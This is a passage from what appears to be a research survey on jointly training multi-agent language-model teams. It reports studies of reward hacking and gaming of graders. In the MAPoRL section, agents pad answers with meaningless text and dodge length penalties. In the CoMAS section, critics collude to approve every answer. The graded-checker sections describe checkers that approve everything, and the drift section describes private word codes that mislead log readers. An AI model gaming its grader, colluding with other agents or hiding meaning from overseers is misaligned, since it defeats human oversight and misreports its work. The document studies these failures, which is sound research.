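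### When joint training made reports worse

The clearest numbers on fixed and trained subagents come from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*. They first trained a model on example transcripts, and then continued with reinforcement learning in three ways, using the same questions each time. A language-model judge labelled each subagent report as helpful, neutral or harmful by comparing it with the known answer and the evidence that the subagent had found. Accuracy is on BrowseComp:

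| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example transcripts only | 72.5 | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Then orchestrator only | 70.4 | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Then both, with shared reward | 71.0 | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Then both, with filtered credit (LEAD-RL) | 73.5 | 31.5% | 9.9% |

With a plain shared reward, joint training beat fixed subagents by only 0.6 points, and both did worse than the starting model. Helpful reports became rarer when the subagents learned from the team's score, but not when they stayed fixed. Misplaced credit, as in the earlier GRPO example, could produce this pattern. Because the "helpful" label depends on both agents, the pattern could also arise if the orchestrator had started to assign less useful tasks.

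LEAD-RL filters credit according to how a judge classifies each subagent's report. Helpful reports cannot receive a negative advantage, harmful reports cannot receive a positive one, and neutral reports keep the team's advantage. Because the judge's instructions class a cautious failed search as neutral, a subagent that replies "nothing found" without looking could still receive a positive advantage when the team succeeds.

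LEAD-RL scored 3.1 points higher than training with fixed subagents, but only 1 point higher than the starting model. Wu and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores. The rise in helpful reports is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same kind of judge that rated the reports' helpfulness also decided which reports could earn a reward in training.

Together with M-GRPO's results, this suggests that the benefit of joint training depends on how the subagent is rewarded. Subagents improved the team most clearly when a person or model assessed the subagents' own work.

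### Better workers or a better fit

A jointly trained team may beat one with fixed subagents because its subagents have become more skilled, because its orchestrator and subagents are better adapted to each other, or for both reasons.

Learning together seems to matter beyond its effect on individual skill. In a toy game in *MAPoRL* (2025), an agent trained with a fixed partner tended to avoid collaborating, even though the partner was fairly likely to cooperate. Two agents that learned together collaborated more. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports a larger effect on a planning task. Agents trained alone and then put in a team solved 16% of problems, compared with 96% for agents trained as a team. When the experimenters swapped the two agents' roles, success fell to 6%. This shows that the agents had specialised, but not that either depended on its particular partner, because a planner and a tool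 user from different runs might still have worked well together.

Other evidence points to skill. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained one agent to find documents and another to answer from them. The answering agent also did better than two rival systems when given the documents those systems had found, so its skill was not tied to its own searcher. However, it saw only the retrieved documents and none of the searcher's own words, which left little room for a private code.

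For an orchestrator and its subagents, the decisive experiment is a partner swap between two separately trained teams, A and B. Suppose a team with fixed subagents scores 60 and a jointly trained one scores 70. The two explanations predict different results:

| Pairing | If skill explains the gain | If fit explains the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator A, subagents A | 70 | 70 |
| Orchestrator A, subagents B | About 70 | Clearly below 70 |
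| Orchestrator trained with fixed subagents, subagents A | About 70 | About 60 |

M-GRPO keeps the two agents' weights separate, so Hong and colleagues had the models for the last pairing, but they do not report trying it. The papers on WideSeek-R1, Dr. MAS and LEAD-RL do not report exchanging partners between separately trained teams either. Xu and colleagues came closest by pairing the trained model with the untrained one. Feng and colleagues built a team from Qwen and Llama models that performed almost as well as an all-Qwen team, but they trained the mixed team's members together.

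Researchers have studied the messages even less. Only two of the 84 works in Zhang's survey assign a learning signal to individual messages. Hong and colleagues give two examples of how delegation changed in M-GRPO. In one, a puzzle about a Rubik's cube, the untrained main agent sent the subagent to search twice. The trained agent used its own logic tool and called the subagent only once, to check a fact, which is a sensible reduction in delegation.

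In the other example, the question was where the fish from *Finding Nemo* had appeared as a non-native species before 2020, with the answer in US zip codes. Before training, the main agent named the species and asked for government records with zip codes, and the team answered incorrectly. After training, it asked for information about the fish from *Finding Nemo* that became invasive after owners released it, and the team answered correctly. Hong and colleagues attribute the improvement to the clearer instruction.

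But the later instruction leaves out the species' name and the zip codes, though it includes the detail about pet owners. It is not obviously clearer, and the subagent had also been learning. An outsider could understand either version, so there is no sign of a private code. Testing each instruction several times with both the trained and the untrained subagent would show whether the new wording helped, whether the subagent had improved, or whether the wording worked only with the subagent trained alongside the orchestrator.

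## Training planners and executors in turn or in separate roles

Alternating training keeps one agent fixed while the other learns, which removes the moving target that makes joint training unstable. But the learning agent still picks up the habits of its current partner, so the two still adapt to each other, but one at a time rather than simultaneously.

### Repeated best responses

In game theory, a best response is the policy that scores highest with a given partner. Alternating training approximates a series of best responses, in which the manager adjusts to the current worker, then the worker adjusts to the new manager, and so on.

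Suppose that in the two-word game the manager uses "search" and "calculate" in their ordinary sense, but the worker swaps their meanings, so every task fails. If both switch at once to match the other's previous usage, the manager now swaps the meanings while the worker reads them normally. Every task still fails, and this can repeat indefinitely if they keep switching together. If only one of them switches, the next task succeeds. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which updating agents in turn eased this problem for agents that learn independently.

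The order of the turns decides which code the pair ends up with, because the agent that trains first adapts to the one held fixed. If the worker trains first, it learns to read the words in their ordinary sense. If the manager trains first, it learns to write in the reversed code, and the worker then has no reason to change.

With a shared reward, an agent's exact best response can never lower the team's score, because the agent could have kept its old policy. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) describes taking turns this way as coordinate ascent, which optimises one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. In an idealised setting, the process ends at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither agent can raise the score by changing only its own. But according to *Solving Common-Payoff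 Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021), that equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from the best pair of policies.

### Settling on the worse arrangement

Suppose a planner can write either a detailed plan or a rough outline, and an executor can either follow what it receives step by step or improvise. The team's success rates (invented for this example) are:

| | Executor follows the text | Executor improvises |
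|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan | 90% | 30% |
| Rough outline | 20% | 60% |

If the executor starts out improvising, the team succeeds more often when the planner writes outlines (60%) than when it writes detailed plans (30%), so the planner learns to write outlines. The executor then does better by improvising (60%) than by following the outlines (20%), so training stops there. The team would succeed 90% of the time if the planner wrote detailed plans and the executor followed them, but the success rate would fall to 30% if only the planner changed and to 20% if only the executor did.

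The result also depends on where training starts. If the executor follows the text with probability *q*, detailed plans succeed with probability 0.3 + 0.6q and outlines with probability 0.6 − 0.4q, so the planner prefers detailed plans whenever *q* is above 0.3. A pretrained model that usually follows instructions would therefore lead the pair to the better arrangement. Joint training can also get stuck at 60%, where the planner writes outlines and the executor doesn't follow them, because small simultaneous changes by both agents also lower the score.

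### An alternating run that collapsed

*JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested alternating training directly. One language model, the Engineer, writes a harness, a program that runs around a second model, the Solver, keeping track of the task and giving the Solver guidance. The Solver carries out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The Engineer's role is close to a manager's, except that the Engineer writes its guidance as code before the work begins.

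The pair improved after the first stage of alternating training and then got much worse:

| Stage | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 83.0% | 90.5% | 78.5% | 48.5% | 31.5% |

To find out why, Wu and colleagues took the harness from stage 2 and tested it with the Solvers from stages 2 and 3:

| Solver | No harness | Stage 2 harness | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
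| Stage 2 | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 points |
| Stage 3 | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 points |

With the same harness, the later Solver's success rate was 47.5 points lower than the earlier one's. With no harness it was 34.5 points lower, so that much of the drop comes from the Solver's own decline. The other 13.0 points are a loss of compatibility, because the harness hurt the later Solver more than the earlier one.

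In one task, the Solver had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. Because of a bug, the harness did not register the cleaning and kept telling the Solver to find and clean the sponge. The stage 2 Solver still finished in 14 turns. The stage 3 Solver finished in 14 turns without the harness, but with it, the Solver looped until it reached the 50-turn limit.

The manager and worker fit each other poorly here, but nothing suggests that they had developed a private convention. The guidance was wrong but in plain words, so a person reading the log could have seen the error. The pair had not settled on a stable but inferior arrangement either. The score fell from stage to stage, which could not have happened with exact best responses. Real training only approximates best responses, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that approximate updates may lead to pairs that are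 not equilibria.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the Solver may have learned worse habits from bad guidance during training. They do not test this directly, but other runs make it plausible. A Solver trained without a learned harness reached 89.5%, and one trained with harnesses from an untrained Engineer reached 90.5%, so training alone does not make the Solver perform badly.

The length of each turn probably matters. In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a model and searching for a better harness, with a separate model proposing the harness code. Alternating in short turns beat giving each stage one long turn by 5.3 points on search questions and 9.2 on mathematics. Kim and colleagues say each turn must be long enough to tell real improvement from noise, but short enough to avoid over-optimising the model or harness against a version of the other that will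 soon change. Their search keeps the current harness as a candidate and replaces it only with one that scores higher on the problems used for the search. This selection step is closer to a true best response than a gradient update is.

Wu and colleagues' solution was to train both models together with four additions. For example, the Solver gets three updates for every two of the Engineer's, and past attempts count for less if the partner would now behave differently. (HIRO dealt with outdated experience by relabelling the manager's old goals.) Joint training reached 88.5% without the additions, slightly below training the Solver alone, and 97.0% with all four. The trained models also show little sign of depending on their exact partners, since a Solver saved a third of the way through training scored 95.0% with both the harness from that point and the final one.

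### PilotRL: three stages in one model

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, trained a single model to act as planner and executor in household tasks and text games. The planner writes a plan, the executor takes a step, and the planner revises the remaining steps. Training has three stages, each of which also rewards correct formatting:

| Stage | Role trained | Main rewards | Passes through the data |
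|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Executor | Following the plan; completing the task efficiently | 1 |
| 2 | Planner | Quality of the plan; completing the task efficiently | 2 |
| 3 | Both | Completing the task efficiently | 1 |

In Stage 1, DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, writes the plans. In the payoff table, this is like starting with detailed plans, which the executor does best to follow. It should also keep the executor responding to plans in ordinary language, though Lu and colleagues train the executor first for a different reason. They argue that a planner cannot learn much from an executor that ignores its plans.

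Training the executor before the planner helped only slightly. Averaged over three base models and six benchmarks, this order scored 69.6, compared with 68.5 for the reverse order and 67.3 for using all the rewards at once. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower score from using all the rewards at once to conflicting demands from the planning and execution rewards. The roles take turns only in a loose sense, because they share the same weights and training the planner in Stage 2 changes the executor too.

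Lu and colleagues also trained the planner and executor as separate models. The score fell from 69.6 to 65.7, a relative loss they report as 5.63%. They conclude that developing both skills in one model is important. However, the separate models were trained only in Stages 1 and 2, with two passes each, and skipped the joint stage. The loss therefore combines the effects of separate weights and the lack of joint training.

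The most direct hint of co-adaptation comes from a run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in which the planner's score fell slightly when Stage 3 began and then rose again. Lu and colleagues speculate that the planner was adjusting its plans to what the executor could do. The change in reward offers a simpler explanation. Stage 3 stops rewarding plan quality, so a fall in that quality would not be surprising. Part of the planner's score also depends on how closely the executor's actions match the plan, so a change in the executor could lower the score even if the plans stayed the same.

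A researcher could test the conjecture by giving the same saved executor plans from before and after the dip. If the planner had adapted to the executor, the executor should complete more tasks with the later plans, even where the judge rated them lower.

### Memory Intelligence Agent: one turn each

*Memory Intelligence Agent* (Qiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used separate models for the planner and executor, so one could stay fixed while the other learned. The system answers research questions about text and images. An 8-billion-parameter planner uses records of past searches to write a search plan, and a 7-billion-parameter executor carries it out. If the first answer seems inadequate, the planner can revise the plan once.

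Qiao and colleagues first trained the executor with the planner fixed, and then the planner with the executor fixed. The two rewards overlap but are not identical:

R_executor = 0.7 × (correct answer) + 0.2 × (successful tool use) + 0.1 × (format)

R_planner = 0.7 × (correct final answer) + 0.2 × (correct first answer) + 0.05 × (sensible decision to revise or not) + 0.05 × (format)

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that agents learning together generally have no single quantity that they all improve. When their rewards differ, the guarantee that each training turn will not lower the score does not strictly hold. One agent could increase its own smaller reward terms while making the other's job harder, although the large shared reward for a correct answer limits this.

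Qiao and colleagues call this alternating training, but each agent has only one turn. The executor learns from an untrained planner and never adapts to the trained one. With so few turns, a code between them has little chance to drift. But the planner keeps learning while the system is in use and the executor stays fixed, so the planner can continue to pick up phrasings that suit that executor.

The paper's main ablations add components one at a time. They do not reverse the training order, repeat the cycle or compare alternating with joint training, so they cannot show whether alternation helped. The closest evidence for alternation is that the trained planner beat an untrained one four times its size by 2.4 points on image questions and 1.7 on text questions. Qiao and colleagues credit alternating training for this gain, but training the planner with a frozen worker could have produced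 it too.

They also replaced the executor with commercial models. On LiveVQA, a set of questions about images, the system raised GPT-5.4's score by 8.9 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 1.8. The planner trained more with each new executor, so these gains, which they describe as generalisation, do not show that a planner trained with one executor can work with another without further training.

### AT-GRPO: training both roles together

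*Stronger-MAS* keeps the roles separate but trains them at the same time. Its method, AT-GRPO, addresses a problem with using GRPO in multi-turn conversations. GRPO compares several replies to the same prompt, but by the second turn each rollout's prompt includes what its agents wrote in the first, so no two rollouts share a prompt and their replies can't be compared.

At each agent's turn, AT-GRPO generates four replies to the same conversation, compares them with one another, and continues from the one with the highest reward. The reward adds a team score to a score for the agent's own job. In a programming team, for example, the team score is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The agent that writes new tests also earns reward when a known correct program passes them.

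If training always continues from the best reply, each agent could come to rely on a better partner than it will have in deployment. Training keeps the best of the partner's four attempts, but in deployment the partner makes only one.

The researchers compared one shared model with a separate model for each role, using Qwen3 models of two sizes:

| Benchmark | 1.7B, shared | 1.7B, separate | 8B, shared | 8B, separate |
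|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS (programming) | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

They conclude that separate models suit programming, where writing code and writing tests are distinct jobs, and that sharing can help in mathematics, where the roles overlap. The programming results fit this conclusion, but the mathematics results are less clear because the larger separate models did better on both AIME tests. The table also doesn't support the idea that separate weights are generally a handicap. That makes the missing joint stage a more likely cause of PilotRL's loss, though the tasks and roles differ too much to settle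 the matter.

### What exchanging the roles can show

The earlier finding that exchanging roles cut success from 96% to 6% comes from the same researchers' path-finding task. One agent writes code to find a route across a grid, and the other checks the result and gives the final moves. The full results, for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, were:

| Training and test | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained team | 10% |
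| Each agent trained alone and tested alone | 11% and 14.5% |
| Agents trained alone, then combined | 16% |
| Agents trained together | 96% |
| Agents trained together, then given each other's roles | 6% |

The gap between 16% and 96% does not show that both agents had to learn at once, because an agent trained alone also never receives a partner's messages. It would receive them if it were trained beside a fixed partner. The ablation did not include a team trained in turns, which would separate the benefit of practising with a partner from the benefit of learning at the same time.

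After the agents swapped roles, the team did slightly worse than an untrained one. This is a sign that the agents had specialised, but it doesn't show how they communicate. Specialists would fail after a swap whether they wrote to each other in plain English or a private code, because neither would have learned the other's job.

The role-swap test can also miss a private code. When one shared model plays both roles, swapping them leaves the same weights in each role, so the score cannot change, even if the model has learned to write "check this briefly" and read it as "skip the check". To detect such a code, a researcher has to keep each agent in its role and change only its partner, or reword the messages between them.

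## Teams in which one agent grades another

When one agent's judgement counts towards the reward, a team can score higher without doing better work. A second agent that checks the work may catch a mistake that the first one missed. But if the checker's approval also earns the reward, both agents gain when the checker stops looking for mistakes.

### A solver and its checker

Suppose a solver gets 60% of problems right, and a checker approves or rejects each answer. The most rewarding way to check depends on what the reward measures:

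| Checker's habit | Both agents earn 1 when the checker approves | Checker earns 1 when it agrees with an outside answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Judge every answer accurately | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The first reward also weakens the solver's reason to improve. Let *s* be the share of problems the solver gets right, and *a* the share of wrong answers that the checker approves. If the checker approves every right answer, the pair's average reward is

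s + (1 − s)a

Let *s* be the share of problems the solver gets right and *a* the share of wrong answers the checker approves. Raising *s* increases the expected reward at the rate 1 − *a*, and raising *a* increases it at the rate 1 − *s*. With *s* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.2, the solver's rate of gain from being right is still high, at 0.8. Once *a* reaches 0.9, that rate is only 0.1, although the solver still gets 40% of problems wrong. When the checker approves everything, all rollouts score the same and the solver stops learning.

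That shortcut requires the checker to learn, but a solver can also exploit a checker that never changes, for instance by writing very short answers if the checker approves those. This reward hack is one-sided because only the solver learns, as with spurious parallelism in Kimi K2.5, where only the orchestrator learned.

To tell the two apart, a researcher can take the trained solver's answers and score them again with a copy of the grader saved before training, and with an answer key:

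| What happened | Trained grader | Earlier copy | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver improved | High | High | High |
| The solver found a weakness in the grader | High | High | Low |
| The grader's standards changed | High | Low | Low |

In the last case, the grader may have become lenient towards all solvers, or it may respond to a signal found only in its own solver's answers. Giving the trained grader wrong answers from an untrained solver would distinguish the two, because a lenient grader would approve those answers too.

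### MAPoRL: a grader that stops learning first

*MAPoRL* fully trained a verifier, a language model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, before training the agents. The researchers trained the verifier on right and wrong solutions to 7,463 school mathematics problems and 10,000 logic questions, using the known answers as labels. They then trained the agents on different questions so that the agents would not overfit to the verifier. The known answers therefore influenced the agents' training only through the verifier, which judged 91% of mathematics solutions and 92% of logic solutions correctly.

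Several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The verifier scores each answer separately, and the discussion affects an agent's reward through the way those scores are combined. In one version, an agent's reward for a reply averages the score of that reply with the whole group's average score in each later turn. In the paper's example, a person grows five new arms and three new legs, and the agents must find the total. One agent first answered 2, which scored 0.168. In the next turn all three agents answered 8, with an average score of 0.840. Counting only those two turns, the wrong first reply would earn (0.168 + 0.840) / 2, or about 0.50, because the group's next answers scored higher.

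The researchers also added bonuses for changing a wrong answer to a right one, and penalties for the reverse. When they used a larger incentive for siding with a correct majority, the share of cases in which an agent abandoned a right answer held by most of the group fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. The incentives had a modest effect on overall accuracy.

The evidence that agents need to train together comes from the toy game mentioned earlier. In its simplest form, two agents each choose between answering alone and contributing a partial idea. A partial idea is less likely to be right immediately, but the agents always succeed if both contribute one. Suppose answering alone succeeds 60% of the time and a single partial idea 50%. Contributing is then the better choice only if the partner contributes at least 25% of the time. When both agents are learning, each can contribute more often and so give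 the other more reason to contribute. However, the game involved no language models, and the researchers calculated an equilibrium to represent the "jointly trained" agents instead of training them.

In its experiments with actual language models, the paper compares co-trained agents with untrained ones and with agents that had imitated good discussions. It does not report a run in which one model learned while its partners stayed fixed. Co-training seemed to improve discussion in particular. Without discussion, the trained models solved 60.4% and 61.1% of the mathematics problems, about the same as the untrained model's 60.9%. When agents trained on the logic questions discussed mathematics problems, they reached 72.0% after three turns, compared with 64.0% for untrained agents.

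That last result is hard to explain as exploitation of the logic verifier, because the test used real answers on a different subject. But the prompts showed each agent the verifier's score for every answer, so the agents may have learned in part to trust high-scoring answers, which is useful only where a good verifier is available.

The agents exploited the verifier during development. They wrote answers too short to contain any reasoning, and when the researchers penalised replies under 50 tokens, some agents got around the rule with alternative end markers. On the logic questions, they produced meaningless text to reach the required length. They also repeated tokens and added stray characters after the final answer. The researchers added a penalty or a check for each behaviour and report that this greatly reduced the problem, but they give no counts. Only the agents adapted, because the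 verifier, though built on the same kind of model, was no longer learning and could not become more lenient.

### CoMAS: agents that reward one another

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, trained agents without any answer key. Four copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with its own weights, discuss a question, and the system picks one at random for each step. One agent proposes a solution, one criticises it, and one reads both and gives the solution a score from 1 (a fatal mistake) to 3 (correct). The rewards are

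solver's reward = (score − 1) / 2

critic's reward = (3 − score) / 2

A score of 3 gives the solver 1 and the critic 0, and a score of 1 gives the solver 0 and the critic 1. The scorer gets no reward for the score it chooses and loses a point if the score is unreadable, so it has no direct incentive to be generous. Its grading still changes during training, because the same weights are also being trained to solve and criticise.

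Xue and colleagues present a steady average reward of about 0.5 as a sign of stable training. But the solver's and critic's rewards always add up to 1, so their average would be 0.5 even if the scorer gave every solution full marks.

Their comparison with an answer key is more informative. They turned the rewards into right-or-wrong predictions and reported how many approved solutions were right and how many right solutions won approval. From these figures one can estimate how often wrong solutions won approval, assuming that the solutions were right as often as those in the validation set:

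| Training step | Solutions that were right | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 20% | 19% |
| 10 | 42% | 38% | 32% |
| 30 | 46% | 29% | 24% |

By step 30 the agents approved only about 26% of solutions, although 46% were right, so scores did not inflate. Xue and colleagues conclude that the rewards became more accurate as the agents improved, but the share of right solutions approved fell after step 10, and approval barely distinguished right solutions from wrong ones at any point. In a published example, the correct length of a copper wire was about 5,000 cm, but the scorer gave 2 to a solution that answered 5,000 and 3 to one that answered 4,840.

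### What happened when CoMAS lost a step

Xue and colleagues also trained a version without the scoring step. Critics judged the solver correct or incorrect, the solver's reward was the share of critics who judged it correct, and the critics earned reward for agreeing with one another.

As in the two-word game, each critic does best by moving towards what the other already tends to do. When both approve more than half of all solutions, training pushes both towards approving every solution, right or wrong. The average reward started at about 0.8 and climbed towards 1.0 as the critics came to approve everything.

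In one example, a solver had to calculate the voltage across a copper strip in a magnetic field. The correct value is about 16 millionths of a volt, but the solver answered 0.95 volts, copying the number the question gave for the field's strength. Both critics approved this answer, one of them after reporting a calculation error and then repeating the same faulty calculation.

This is a collusive shortcut that the agents learned jointly, because a critic receives a reward for approving a wrong answer only if the other critics also approve it. ReMA's reward for agreement between answers produced a shortcut for a similar reason. Solvers may also have learned to write more persuasive solutions, and rescoring those solutions with the original critics would show how much that contributed.

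Removing the criticism step, so that agents judged solutions directly, had the opposite effect. The agents became stricter, and the average reward fell from about 0.8. One judge rejected a chemistry solution for an approximation that the solution had not made. Xue and colleagues had not expected the decline and do not explain it. Without an outside answer to check against, the grading drifted in either direction depending on the design.

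The shortcut did little damage to the agents' own abilities. These are averages over the paper's seven benchmarks, for one direct answer and for a vote among several answers:

| Version | One answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Full scheme, four agents | 55.7 | 58.9 |
| Full scheme, two agents | 54.5 | 57.8 |
| No scoring | 54.1 | 56.6 |
| No criticism | 53.4 | 56.2 |

According to the paper, the ablations used two agents, so the two-agent row is the fairer comparison. The version without scoring earned nearly perfect rewards during training but performed about the same afterward as it had before. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have thought it was the most successful run.

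### MarsRL: a separate reward for each role

In *MarsRL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) trained one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to act as solver, verifier and corrector on mathematics problems. The verifier either accepts the solution or writes a bug report, which the corrector uses to revise the solution.

All rewards depend on reference answers. The solver and corrector each earn a positive reward when their own answer matches the reference. The verifier earns one when it accepts a solution that matches or rejects one that does not. The verifier is also trained, but its approval never enters the solver's reward, so the two cannot gain by having the verifier approve everything.

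Liu and colleagues separated the rewards for a different reason. If all three agents shared a reward for the final answer, a verifier could reject a correct solution, the corrector could return the right answer anyway, and the false alarm would earn a reward. To see how much this matters, suppose again that the solver is right 60% of the time. Let the corrector keep a right answer right 95% of the time and repair a wrong one 30% of the time:

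| Verifier's habit | Reward for the final answer | Reward for its own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reject everything | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Judge accurately | 0.72 | 1.00 |

With the shared reward, accurate checking earns only 0.03 more than rejecting everything. With a reward for its own verdict, it earns 0.60 more.

Even when it is graded against an answer key, a verifier can earn a high reward without checking solutions. If the solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything earns an average reward of 0.9. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which solutions the verifier would see in training, and giving priority to wrong ones worked best. The verifier became better at detecting errors, and the whole system scored higher.

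The reward also depends only on the verdict. A verifier earns the full reward for rejecting a wrong solution even if the bug it reports does not exist, and for accepting a correct answer that was a lucky guess.

Before training, adding the verifier and corrector slightly lowered the model's scores. Afterwards it raised them:

| | AIME 2025, solver alone | AIME 2025, full system | BeyondAIME, solver alone | BeyondAIME, full system |
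|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.5 | 85.6 | 64.9 | 63.3 |
| After training | 91.1 | 93.3 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

Liu and colleagues then paired the trained verifier and corrector with solvers that had not trained alongside them. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 86.2 on AIME 2025 alone, 88.3 when it also did its own checking and correcting, and 91.2 with the trained pair. The verifier had therefore learned to check solutions in general and did not depend on conventions shared with its own solver. Because the verifier and corrector were tested together, the results cannot rule out private conventions in the bug reports that pass between them.

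The paper reports no inflated scores, and its design guards against them. But it includes no run with a shared reward, so it does not show whether the false alarms that worried Liu and colleagues would have spread under one.

### The survey's claim of verifier collusion

Zhang's survey uses the term "verifier collusion" for the drift described earlier between a grader and agents from the same model family. Zhang lists it as one of five recurring failures in multi-agent rewards and states that published work has reported each of them.

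The works the survey cites for collusion between a judge and a solver do not show it happening. Two are benchmarks, one testing how well models criticise code and the other using a model to judge visual, interactive programs. They could help identify a poor judge, but neither trains a judge and a solver together. The survey also lists collusion as the main risk for a group of four training methods. It links one of these, a debate-based reward, to a different failure, in which agents pad their messages to win credit. Another of the four sets an attacker against a defender to make models safer.

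A third method, *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to the situation described. It uses one model to write questions, answer them and judge both. The judge has no answer key, and its reward depends only on the format of its output. Since all three roles share weights, learning to answer also changes the judge. The same judge applies both safeguards, a strict marking scheme and a filter that drops poorly rated questions. This design makes collusion possible, but the trained model improved by an average of 4.54% on outside benchmarks, so the judge's scores probably kept some useful information.

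Zhang presents the fourth, *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), as an example of a remedy. The paper trains a critic to assess translations of mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and also checks the translations with a compiler. The compiler does not change as the models train, but it can confirm only that a translation is valid Lean. The critic still has to judge whether the translation means the same as the original.

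CoMAS provides better evidence for the claim, though Zhang discusses it only elsewhere in the survey and does not cite it for collusion. The version without scoring shows that agents from the same model family can drift together until their approval is uninformative. The full CoMAS scheme used the same model family but rewarded the agents differently, and its scores did not inflate. A shared family is therefore not enough to cause collusion.

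This also casts doubt on the only fix Zhang found, taking the verifier from another model family, which Zhang also calls brittle. In the solver–checker example, approving everything earns a reward of 1.0 whichever family the checker comes from. Xue and colleagues trained a Qwen model with a Llama model and got better benchmark scores, but they used the full scheme, so they did not test whether mixing families prevents the shortcut.

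## Whether trained agents can still work with a different partner

Two agents that train together can change what their words mean as well as the standards they grade by. The change may go unnoticed until one of them has to work with a different partner. An early, closely measured example comes from small translation models that had learned human language before they trained together on a task.

### How "child" became "punk"

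In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained two agents to translate French picture captions into German. The first agent read the French and wrote an English message, and the second read only that message and wrote the German. Each agent had already learned its step from human translations.

In joint training, the first agent earned more reward the more probable the second agent found the correct German. The second learned to produce that German from whatever message it received. The basic reward ignored the quality of the English, but Lee and colleagues had human English captions to compare it with. They measured both languages in BLEU, a score that rises as a translation shares more words and phrases with a human one:

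| Training | English message | German result |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second agent only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, with rewards for fluency and for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training both agents on the task alone raised the German score by 8.2 points and cut the English score by more than half. This loss of ordinary language is called language drift. Much of it was crude, with the first agent repeating words, dropping small ones such as "to", and in one message calling an old man an "old teaching".

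One model also developed a private convention, using "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child". In the published examples, the second agent still wrote the German word for a child. No training text had linked the two English words, so the agents must have linked them during joint training. A new partner who read "punk" literally would have misunderstood the message.

The table also suggests that drift was unnecessary. Training only the second agent, with the English left unchanged, produced 6.1 of the 8.2 points gained. Both versions with extra rewards beat the unconstrained pair in German as well as in English. Training on the task reward alone did not find these better codes, which were closer to English.

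The reward for fluency came from a separate language model that judged the English without seeing the French, so a fluent sentence about the wrong thing could earn the reward. Lee and colleagues found fewer swapped words like "punk" under this reward, and none after they added the reward for matching the picture. A supervisor reading a log can be misled in the same way, because some words in a log written in good English can still have private meanings.

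### Relearning the language from a teacher

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried to stop the drift without judging the language. Their method starts with a pretrained agent, the student. A copy of the student, the teacher, trains briefly on the task with a partner. The teacher then writes messages for a set of examples, and the student learns to imitate them for a limited number of steps. The next round starts from that student.

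The limit on imitation matters because a learner with little practice picks up regular patterns more easily than oddities. If the teacher has begun to repeat words at random, the student will probably not copy the repetitions exactly. The limit offers less protection against a swap the teacher makes every time, such as "punk" for "child", because that is also a regular pattern.

In the same translation game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English at its pretrained level. A separate language model usually assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to that of the teacher it had just imitated. A test of meaning, in which a program had to find the right picture from the English message, showed neither loss nor improvement.

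The agents' language drifted again when the procedure stopped, even after the procedure had run for a long time. Lu and colleagues switched to ordinary joint training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, and each time the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising.

An older remedy, supervised self-play, mixes human examples into the joint training. Lu and colleagues found that the English drifted when the human examples had little weight. When the examples had enough weight to stop the drift, the German score ended 0.9 to 3.6 points below that of their own method, seeded iterated learning. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, reports that supervised self-play tended to collapse late in training and that agents trained by seeded iterated learning gave human-written text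 a lower probability. The group combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

These agents were tiny by current standards and had learned English from transcripts of talks. A modern language model starts with far stronger habits of language use, and training often penalizes departures from them.

### How strongly a penalty protects plain language

The standard GRPO objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model that training started from. Leaving out the details of the algorithm, training maximises

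expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

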